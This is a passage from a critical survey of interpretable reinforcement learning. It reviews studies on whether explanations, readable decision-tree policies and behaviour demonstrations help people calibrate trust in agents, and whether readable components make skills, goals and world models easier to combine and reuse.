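People who saw both the value bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group ($p = 0.005$). The bars seem to account for more of the improvement. People who saw the bars did better than those who didn't ($p = 0.012$), while the corresponding difference for the maps was not significant ($p = 0.086$). However, the scoring favoured the bars, because participants earned points for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, which someone could learn by reading them. Of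 the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars.

The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy depended mostly on the particular turn, and no group improved over time. In some turns, the agent's choice was so counterintuitive that every group did no better than random guessing. In three others, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group the highest. The correct answer in one of these turns was simply the enemy with the lowest health. Control participants found it, while participants with more information tried to account for all of it. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

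Eight people, all of whom had seen the value bars, noticed that the agent expected large penalties for damaging its friends, although it never attacked them unless it had no other choice. It expected these penalties because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and the values it learned included those mistakes. This is a good reason to distrust the displayed values but not necessarily the agent's choices, which Anderson and colleagues considered high quality. Seeing such a fault can therefore also lead people to rely on an agent too little.

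In another task, described in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), importance maps alone, which marked important objects, were as helpful as plain screenshots to people predicting what a Pacman agent would do.

A causal model may be more useful because it links an action to its consequences. For example, an agent might build a barracks because it needs soldiers, and need soldiers because it has to destroy the enemy's base. Madumal and colleagues used causal models to answer questions about why an agent did or didn't take an action. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report that people who received these answers understood an agent's strategy better in a simplified StarCraft II combat game. This is evidence about post hoc explanations, because the method explains a policy the agent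 has already learned. Better understanding also doesn't show that people relied on the agent at the right times.

### Working beside an agent with a visible decision tree

Many people who rely on an agent are also doing their own work, and reading about the agent's decisions takes attention away from it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured this effect in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them. A person and a virtual robot worked together to make a house. The robot collected materials and crafted some of the parts, while the person did all the building.

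The robot used two small decision trees, one to infer what the person was doing and one to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand as stand-ins for learned ones, so the experiments test what people do with a readable policy but not whether training can produce a good one. Participants saw no explanation, a short status message giving the trees' current outputs, or the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted.

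In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play, which stopped every two minutes for questions. Both explanations helped them understand how the robot made decisions. Compared with no explanation, only the trees significantly improved their answers about what it would do next or under different conditions. This is good evidence that people can learn something useful from a readable policy when they have no other task.

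In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves, and the researchers measured how long each team took to finish the house. Participants' times when building the house alone had formed two clusters, so the researchers called the faster 17 experts and the other 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the status message than with no explanation, but not with the trees, although the trees contained more information. Experts took longer when they had an explanation, and were slower with both trees than with only the one that chose actions.

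Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it only distracted them. This fits the results, but the groups were small, and the researchers sorted people into novices and experts after seeing how quickly they built. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Participants believed they were working with three different robots. They rated the one with visible trees as more intelligent than the one without an explanation, and as a better teammate. Among the 15 people who saw only the action tree, stated trust was also higher. All three robots ran the same program, so the explanation probably caused these differences. The trust may have been deserved, because the researchers had tuned the robot to be helpful, but the trees made it seem more capable even when they slowed the experts down.

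### Seeing a policy and being able to change it

To find out whether seeing a policy helps, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, gave two groups the same agent but let only one of them read its policy. The study used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup. Each of 50 participants played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more by cooperating. There were ten people in each group:

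| Partner's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | People saw the tree and could edit it |
| Decision tree | The agent trained for five more minutes, then people saw the tree |
| Decision tree | People saw the tree, which never changed |
| Same decision tree | People did not see the tree |
| Neural network | People saw nothing of the policy |

People who could see the unchanging tree did not score significantly better than those with the same tree hidden. Ten people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The trees also had only two or three final branches, so people may have had little left to learn from reading them after a round or two of play.

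Being able to edit the tree was more useful. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit it had higher best scores than those who could only look at it, and they improved significantly over the four rounds. This is a rare case in which people who hadn't built an agent changed its readable policy and got better results. They had to be able to read the tree to edit it, so readability may help mainly by giving people control. In the other kitchen, however, editing brought no significant improvement.

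In the kitchen with the barrier, people with the neural partner outscored every group with a tree. In the other kitchen, they outscored the groups whose trees they couldn't edit, but their lead over the group with the editable tree wasn't significant. The neural partner was already the better player before it was paired with people. With the simulated partners used in training, it averaged 403 points in the kitchen with the barrier and 295 in the other, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. Its higher scores with people therefore aren't evidence that opaque agents make better teammates when skill is equal. In the other kitchen, every group scored well below the 408 points that two simple cooperating programs earned.

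In that kitchen, participants also trusted the neural partner more than the hidden tree, and they generally rated agents higher when they performed better. People can evidently learn something about an agent's overall ability by playing with it, but this doesn't show that they knew which situations the agent would handle badly. Participants had to work with whichever partner they received, so the study measured teamwork and stated trust but not decisions about when to rely on the agent.

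Readable policies can perform as well as less readable ones. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write Overcooked policies as decision trees in code. One tree predicts what the partner will do, and another chooses a complementary action. After a trial game, the language model picks out a branch that caused problems and proposes a revision, which the method keeps only if the score doesn't drop. With AI partners in five kitchens, the finished trees scored 35.4% higher on average than eight other agents, most of them neural.

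The researchers also tested the trees with human partners. The full method had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, ahead of one version that didn't use its prediction of the partner when acting and another that made no prediction. All three versions were decision trees, so the result supports predicting what a partner will do but doesn't test whether letting the partner read the policy helps. For the trials with human partners, the study reports only team reward, so it provides no evidence about trust.

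### Who benefits from a readable policy?

Several of these results depend on what people already know. An engineer may find it easy to edit a tree that another user can't follow. In the Overcooked study, participants familiar with decision trees improved more in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Participants gave the editing interface an average usability score of 58, but individual scores ranged from below 35 to above 75.

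A plain-language explanation can help people with less technical experience. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees, programs and text as explanations of an agent. People with little computer science experience predicted the agent's actions better from one version of the text than from a tree or program. More experienced people favored trees and programs more. Text was also more popular overall, but its popularity may not reflect how well people can predict the agent from it.

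Giving everyone a simpler explanation has a drawback, however. In Minecraft, the short status message helped novices work faster but didn't significantly help viewers predict the robot's future actions. Someone deciding whether to use a robot in future needs those predictions more than someone busy with a building task. An interface could show the short message during work and the full tree afterwards, which would probably suit both purposes, but neither study by Paleja and colleagues tested this.

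### What people can learn from behaviour alone

Designers can also show people how an agent behaves without revealing any of its internal model. These demonstrations are an important control for readable agents because they work with any policy. Studies of them provide some of the best evidence on calibrated trust.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short video summaries of the agents' play. Some summaries showed typical moments, while others showed varied moments in which the agent's values for different actions were far apart, so the choice mattered a lot. Half of the participants also saw importance maps over the video. For each pair of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf and received a bonus for correct answers.

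Without maps, people chose the better agent more often if they had seen the important moments. Adding maps made no significant difference with either kind of summary, though there was a weak trend in their favour with typical moments. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their choices. One wondered whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or to concentrate on a small area. People can't tell that from a map, because it shows what affects the agent's choice but not whether the choice is good.

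Asking people to choose between agents reveals more than a questionnaire does, but the choice still concerns the agents' overall ability. Sequeira and Gervasio describe an earlier study by Huang and colleagues that also asked about particular situations. People saw critical moments from two Pong policies, one of which had trained for much longer. They then said whether they trusted each policy and whether they would take control from it in various states. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, seeing the critical moments led to an appropriate level of trust.

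Genuine clips of an agent's behaviour can mislead people, just as a faithful rule can, depending on which moments are selected. Sequeira and Gervasio found that people form wrong expectations if they see only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones. People judged the agent's general ability more accurately when they saw states it visits often together with states it visits rarely.

### Deciding when to reject an agent

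Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell that an agent has become worse. They analysed results from 280 people who trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's actions, and the program proposed, as an update, the policy from a pre-trained set that best matched the corrections. The researchers had told participants that an update could improve the agent or make it worse.

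A control group received each update automatically. The other three groups first watched the old and new policies side by side, then accepted or rejected the update. One group saw the policies on the board where its members had given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

In the control group, 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, so someone who accepted every update would be right about two thirds of the time but would never reject a bad one. When an update did not improve the average score, people who saw the same board chose the better policy 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference ($p = 0.0002$). The demonstration helped people distrust an update when they should.

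After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. People who had seen the boards with the largest differences chose the agent most often, but only the gap between them and the random-board group was significant. Within the largest-differences group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves, which is more convincing evidence of calibration. The other groups showed no such pattern. The researchers would also have to compare each agent's score with the person's own to find out whether that person made the right choice.

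The questionnaires alone would not have shown the benefit. All three groups that saw the demonstrations were similarly satisfied with them overall. People who watched the same board felt more strongly that they could see how their corrections had changed the agent, but they were worse at recognising whether it had improved in general.

The method also used the true reward, which designers may lack in practice, to find the board where the policies' scores differed most. If their reward is wrong, the method may choose boards that hide the behaviour people should worry about. A readable policy could help, because someone might notice that it relies on the wrong object even if its score is high.

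### Convincing explanations of bad agents

Seeing the Minecraft robot's policy made the robot seem more intelligent to people, so a visible policy might also make a robot seem more intelligent than it is. The experiments with readable teammates can't show whether this happens, because participants were never asked to accept or reject an agent with a known fault. People may also come up with favorable explanations of an agent's behavior themselves, as Atrey and colleagues found researchers doing with importance maps.

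An experimenter could test the danger by letting people decide when to take over from two agents, one reliable and one with a fault that matters in some situations. Both agents would have equally short and tidy decision trees, which only some participants would see. If seeing the tree made people rely more on both agents in every situation, it would merely be persuasive. If it made them rely less on the faulty agent only where its fault mattered, it would have helped them make the decision that Rudin and colleagues describe. Another group should see well-chosen clips of each agent's behaviour, since such clips have already helped people reject bad updates without showing them any part of the policy.

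## Does interpretability make parts easier to combine and reuse?

An engineer may want to reuse only one part of an agent, such as its skill at opening doors or its model of how a ball flies. If that part fits into another system, the engineer doesn't have to train it again. The requirements for fitting depend on what the engineer is combining, as the warehouse robot example shows.

| What the engineer combines | Example | What has to match |
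|---|---|---|
| Skills in sequence | The robot drives to a shelf, then lifts a box | The lifting skill must work from wherever the driving skill stops |
| Goals | The robot should deliver quickly and also save power | The agent must measure both on a common scale |
| A planner and learned skills | A planner orders the deliveries, and neural networks do the driving | The planner's facts must describe the situations in which each skill works |
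| Parts of different agents | A new robot takes over an old robot's policy for lifting | The new robot's perception must give the policy the information it expects |

Readable names are one way to help engineers match parts. If a robot's perception module outputs "box, 2 metres ahead", an engineer can connect it to any policy that takes the distance to a box as input, and can see beforehand if the policy uses centimetres instead.

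The main objection is that parts need a shared interface to combine, and that interface need not be readable. PoE-World's small programs combine well because they all output probabilities for the same property, and multiplying those probabilities would make sense even if nobody could read the programs. Readable names may also not be enough to make parts interchangeable. Object-based Atari agents got worse when researchers replaced their nearly perfect object lists with the output of a learned extractor.

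### Combining goals with features nobody has to read

Successor features give the objection a mathematical form. The method starts, like value decomposition, from a reward that is a weighted sum. The agent counts certain events, called features and written $\phi$, and a list of weights $w$ states how much each one is worth. For a policy $\pi$, the agent learns the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect after taking action $a$. The value of the action is then

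$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big]\cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

The weights $w$ don't appear in $\psi$, so the agent can evaluate an old policy on a new goal by changing $w$, without retraining. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the weights as preferences for the features.

An agent that has several policies can combine them by generalised policy improvement. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its policies:

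$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_w(s,a)$$

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the combined policy performs at least as well as every policy in the set if the values are exact. If the values are approximate, the theorem allows for a shortfall that depends on the size of their error.

Suppose an agent that collects coloured balls has two policies, one that learned to collect red balls and one that learned to collect blue ones. The table shows how many balls the agent expects to collect if it goes left or right now and then follows one of the two policies.

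| | Then the red policy | Then the blue policy |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 4 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 3 blue |
| Go right | 2 red, 0 blue | 1 red, 5 blue |

The new goal is to collect both colours, at one point each. The four values are 5, 4, 2 and 6, so the agent goes right and can expect at least 6 points. The red policy alone would go left and earn 5. The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can switch between the policies and may do better than either. If each blue ball instead subtracts a point, the values become 3, −2, 2 and −4, and the agent goes left.

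The same agent could work with numbers that nobody understands. Suppose it stores two mixtures, three times the red balls plus the blue ones, and the red balls plus twice the blue ones. For going right and then following the blue policy, it stores 8 and 11. With weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the value is $1.6 + 4.4 = 6$, as before. The other three values don't change either, so the agent behaves identically. In general, if an invertible matrix $M$ mixes the features, then

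$$\psi \cdot w = (M\psi)\cdot(M^{-\top}w)$$

Named features make it easier for a person to tell the agent its goal. The person can write a weight of −1 next to "blue" instead of providing examples of rewards and letting a program fit the weights. The names don't affect how well the policies combine.

This way of combining policies also avoids the problem that left an agent standing still between two goals, because each value is for a single policy that pursues the complete goal. Walking to either goal is worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth 0.9, so the agent walks to one of them.

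The guarantee doesn't ensure a good combined policy if every stored policy is bad at the new goal. Weights also can't express a goal that depends on something no feature counts, such as yellow balls. $\psi$ depends on how the environment works, so it becomes wrong if someone moves a wall. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that generalised policy improvement doesn't need successor features. Any method that estimates each policy's value on the new goal will do.

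### Skills with readable boundaries

Combining skills in sequence requires more attention to where each skill begins and ends. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give every skill a set of entry conditions, a set of exit conditions, a time limit and a policy. A skill meets its specification if, from every state $s$ in its entry set $I$, it reaches its exit set $F$ in time with at least a required probability $p$:

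$$\Pr(\text{reach } F \text{ in time} \mid \text{start in } s) \ge p \quad \text{for every } s \in I$$

If one skill succeeds with probability at least 0.95 and the next with probability at least 0.9, the sequence succeeds with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. This bound holds only if the first skill's exit set lies inside the second skill's entry set, meaning that the second skill can start wherever the first ends.

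The word "every" in the specification matters because two skills can each have a high average success rate and still fail often when combined. Suppose the first skill succeeds 95% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time on average but only 50% of the time from the doorway where the first stops. The sequence then succeeds only 47.5% of the time.

Neary and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for any plan that chooses the next skill based on where the last one ended. They also work out what each skill must achieve for the whole system to reach a required success rate.

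They tested this in a labyrinth with 12 skills, most of which cross a single room. The agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, and one in ten actions went wrong at random. The shortest route led through rooms with lava. The program first trained only the four skills on that route and required the one for the upper lava room to succeed 97% of the time. That skill had reached 88% when its training budget ran out. The program then dropped the route and trained the skills for a longer one that avoids the lava, which met the target.

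Neary and colleagues used neural networks for all of these skills. In one version of the experiment, the networks received only images of the agent's immediate surroundings. The measured success rate was enough to identify the weak skill, so nobody had to read a policy. People chose the boundaries, which are easy to read. In a version with a rolling ball, for example, a boundary requires the ball to be within half a metre of a given point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. But the proof needs only sets that fit inside one another, so it would also work for boundaries that a computer can check even if a person can't interpret them.

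The modular system needed fewer than two million training steps, while a single agent trained on the whole task needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues say this comparison is unfair because the single agent didn't know where the task could usefully be divided. More interestingly, in one new task, the program correctly predicted that a combination of skills it had already trained would meet the required success rate, without the agent taking any steps in the new environment.

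In practice, the guarantee is weaker than in the theorem. Neary and colleagues estimated each skill's success rate from 300 runs that started at random places in its entry set, which measures the average case, not the worst. Small errors also add up. A sequence of five skills succeeds about 95% of the time if each skill succeeds 99% of the time, but only about 90% of the time if each succeeds 98% of the time. Even so, the predictions closely matched the measured success rates in the labyrinth. An agent that sees only images also needs a way to recognise that it has reached a boundary, and Neary and colleagues assume it has one.

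### Planners that use learned skills

A planner that works with named facts can arrange skills in an order nobody trained them in. In *TDM* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), people describe the objects in a task and the conditions and effects of each skill. A planner proposes a sequence of skills, and a separate neural network learns each one. If a network succeeds in fewer than 90% of its recent attempts, the plan gets a large penalty for using that skill, and the planner looks for a better plan.

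Lyu and colleagues tried this on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and open a door. They defined 13 skills, such as moving from the lower right ladder to the middle platform. The networks learned ten of them, and the final plan used seven. The agent had learned the move from the ladder to the platform before it could reach the key, as part of a different plan. The planner could later reuse this skill for the trip back with the key because Lyu and colleagues had described it as working "with or without key".

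This is a good example of reuse, and the names made it easy for people to write the planner's rules, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the names. The system that TDM outperformed also had subgoals based on named objects, and Lyu and colleagues classify both systems as interpretable. The two systems differ in whether they have a symbolic planner and in how they define skills, since only TDM specifies where each skill may start. Either difference could explain why TDM learned faster and reached the maximum score more reliably.

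Writing the planner's rules takes work, so Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, let an agent learn them. Their robot moves between rooms, some of which are behind locked doors. From its successes and failures, it learned two rules for reaching a room:

- The robot can go from room X to room Y if a corridor connects them.
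- The robot can go from room X to room Y if it has a key of the same colour as the lock between them.

The rules don't refer to specific rooms, so they also apply to larger maps. When Xu and Fekri moved the robot to maps with more rooms and locks, an agent that kept the rules learned faster than one that used the same method but started without them. This is direct evidence that a readable world model can be worth reusing. But a neural network given the same facts about two rooms and a lock could also apply to any pair of rooms, and Xu and Fekri didn't test one. The environment also supplied the true facts, so the agent never had to recognise a key or a locked door from an image.

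Readable rules could also help people judge which parts suit a new task, though the experiment didn't measure this. In a second task, the robot had to visit coloured circles in a certain order, and it learned that yellow comes after red. If a new task reversed the order, an engineer could see that this rule would be harmful before reusing it. With a neural model, the engineer might not discover the conflict until the robot failed. This is the strongest reason to expect readable parts to be easier to reuse. Researchers could test it by giving people several old rules or models, some of them unsuitable, and measuring how often they choose the right ones.

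### Training an agent to report its current target

An agent's knowledge may also be easier to recombine if it represents each part of a task separately. Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020), in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether making an agent's internal activity more readable has this effect. Their agent moves around a grid and follows instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". They trained one version normally and another that also had to report its current target at every step. In this example, the target is the ball until the agent reaches it, and then the box.

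A diagnostic classifier makes the report. It is a probe like those used to find plans in Sokoban agents, but here it takes part in training. It reads the target from the network's memory, and each wrong answer adds a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \beta \sum_c y_c \log p_c$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual training objective, $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to target $c$, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct target and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is about $0.1\beta$ if the classifier gives the correct target a probability of 0.9, and about $1.6\beta$ if the probability is 0.2. Training reduces the penalty partly by changing the memory so that the current target is easier to read from it.

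As intended, the extra training made the target easier to read from the agent that had learned to report it. The researchers checked this by training new classifiers on the memories of both finished agents. They then replaced one object with one of a colour or type that the agents had never seen. The table gives the percentage of instructions each agent completed, first without and then with the diagnostic classifier.

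| Instructions | New colour | New type of object | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, joined by "before" | 76 → 77 | 22 → 35 | 31 → 41 |
| Two targets, joined by "before" or "after" | 67 → 68 | 12 → 25 | 14 → 40 |
| Two targets, some to visit two or three times | 45 → 59 | 17 → 10 | 28 → 11 |
| Three targets | 48 → 54 | 7 → 24 | 13 → 33 |

The agent with the classifier did better in 10 of the 12 cases, and its average success rate was about 40%, compared with 32% without it. The changes ranged from a gain of 26 percentage points to a loss of 17. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the small differences in the "new colour" column may be due to chance. On the two harder sets of instructions, the agent with the classifier visited objects in the wrong order less often but ran out of time more often. It usually avoided the familiar object when it wasn't yet that object's turn,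 but then failed to find the unfamiliar one.

A further experiment suggests that readability didn't cause the improvement. Van der Meer and colleagues trained another version that had to report its target at most three times per attempt. Its memory was harder to read than that of the agent that reported at every step, yet it did better in five of the six cases tested. Average success rates across the six cases were 37% without reports, 48% with constant reports and 52% with occasional ones. If readability had caused the improvement, constant reports should have helped most.

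Another, simpler reason for doubt is that the training did not depend on what the labels mean to people. If someone had consistently swapped the labels during training, so that "green ball" always stood for a green box and vice versa, the training would have worked equally well, because the classifier treats labels as arbitrary symbols. But the reports would have misled anyone who read them. The agent gained information about which target was current and when it changed, and people could read that information only because the researchers had used the right names.

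### Moving a policy by matching concepts

Two agents that learned the same game separately usually encode it in different ways, so one can't simply use the other's policy. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tries to solve this problem by giving each agent a small set of concepts and working out which ones correspond. The experiments use Go on a board of seven by seven points:

1. Each agent's network turns a board position into 128 numbers.
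2. A clustering method sorts these lists of numbers into 64 groups, which serve as the agent's concepts.
3. A new policy learns to choose moves from the number of the current concept alone.
4. To move this policy to another agent, a program pairs the concepts of the two agents so that their total similarity is as high as possible.
5. The second agent identifies the concept for each board position, and the first agent's policy chooses the move for the matching concept.

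Three agents had networks of the same design. One learned with PPO, another with deep Q-learning, and the third by imitating GnuGo, a conventional Go program. Pravetz tested the transferred policies against GnuGo without further training.

| Policy from | Moved to | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | Q-learning agent | 76.4% |
| PPO agent | Q-learning agent | 69.5% |
| Q-learning agent | PPO agent | 49.8% |
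| Imitation agent | PPO agent | 41.5% |
| Q-learning agent | Imitation agent | 38.7% |
| PPO agent | Imitation agent | 0.0% |

A random player wins 3.5% of games. Pravetz counts the two transfers that won more than half of their games as successes and attributes them to the strength of the original policies. The similarity between the matched concepts didn't predict which transfers would work. However, both successes moved a policy to the same agent, so something about that agent could also explain them. The complete failure happened because the imitation agent assigned every position to a single concept, so the PPO agent's policy always chose to pass.

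The controls make the successes harder to interpret. For the transfer from PPO to Q-learning, Pravetz compared several ways of pairing the concepts in a smaller set of games:

| Pairing | Games won |
|---|---|
| Most similar overall, as in *Prism* | 68.8% |
| Random | 48.4% on average, from 0% to 96% |
| None, so that concept 1 stays concept 1 | 9.2% |
| Each concept separately assigned to its nearest match | 97.2% |

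The last method won almost every game by accident, because it assigned all 64 concepts to a single concept and so left the policy with one fixed choice regardless of the board. Pravetz attributes these wins to a weakness in GnuGo on small boards rather than to a transfer of strategy. But a policy that ignores the board can win 97% of its games, so a 70% win rate is weak evidence that any knowledge of Go was transferred between the agents. Matching by similarity was also not significantly better than random pairing ($p = 0.29$), because random pairing sometimes did extremely well.

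The transferred policy may still be a useful starting point. It won 60% of its games after 50,000 steps of further training, while a policy trained from scratch won only 27% after 400,000 steps. This comparison comes from a single run.

The method failed in Breakout, where policies that chose actions from concepts did no better than random play, even before any transfer. The clusters group similar images together, but a single image doesn't show which way the ball is travelling, so the concepts leave out information the policy needs, whether or not people can read them.

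*Prism* calls its concepts interpretable, but nobody has named them. When Pravetz replaced a position's concept with another, the policy changed its move in 69.4% of cases, so the concepts do influence the choice of move. One concept appeared in 15% of positions, and replacing its moves with random ones cut the win rate from 100% to about 52%, but no one knows what that concept means in terms of Go. The clustering also produces noticeably different groups when it starts from a different random seed. Pravetz suggests describing the concepts in ordinary language as a possible next step. Until someone does, even a convincing transfer would support the objection that a shared interface doesn't have to be readable.

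### Agents that can consult a world model

A part can be accurate, produce output in the right form and still not improve the system. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models, which process images and text, access to a world model. The world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. An agent could try an action in the copy and see the result before deciding what to do in the real environment. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban.

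The table shows average success across the four tasks and how often the agent consulted the world model at least once when it was available.

| Model | Success without world model | Success with world model | Attempts in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | over 99% |
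| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the world model available, one did the same, and two improved slightly. The model that used it most also lost the most. Performance fell further when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate every action first. Some gains on individual tasks were larger, such as GPT-5's improvement from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make better use of the same tool.

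Qian and colleagues attribute the losses to how the agents used the predictions. Agents often repeated themselves without making progress or kept revising their plans without carrying them out, and those that consulted the world model more frequently tended to succeed less. This explanation relies partly on another language model, which sorted the cases by cause. The step limit may also have contributed. In the procedure the paper describes, simulated actions count towards the limit as real ones do, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer steps left for the task.

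In another set of tests, the agents answered questions about images and could use a video generator to show what a scene would look like after some change. Access to the generator made almost no difference to their accuracy. Most models rarely used it, and GPT-5 never did. When agents did use it, they often gave vague instructions and received ambiguous pictures. They also tended to use it to confirm an answer they already favoured, and it could then produce a plausible picture of a wrong answer.

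Qian and colleagues recommend that agents simulate several possibilities and compare the results. A search planner does this automatically, which probably explains why TheoryCoder did better in Baba Is You than a language model that could read a correct world model. To benefit from a good world model, an engineer therefore also needs a component that can use it effectively, and making the world model easier to read doesn't supply one.
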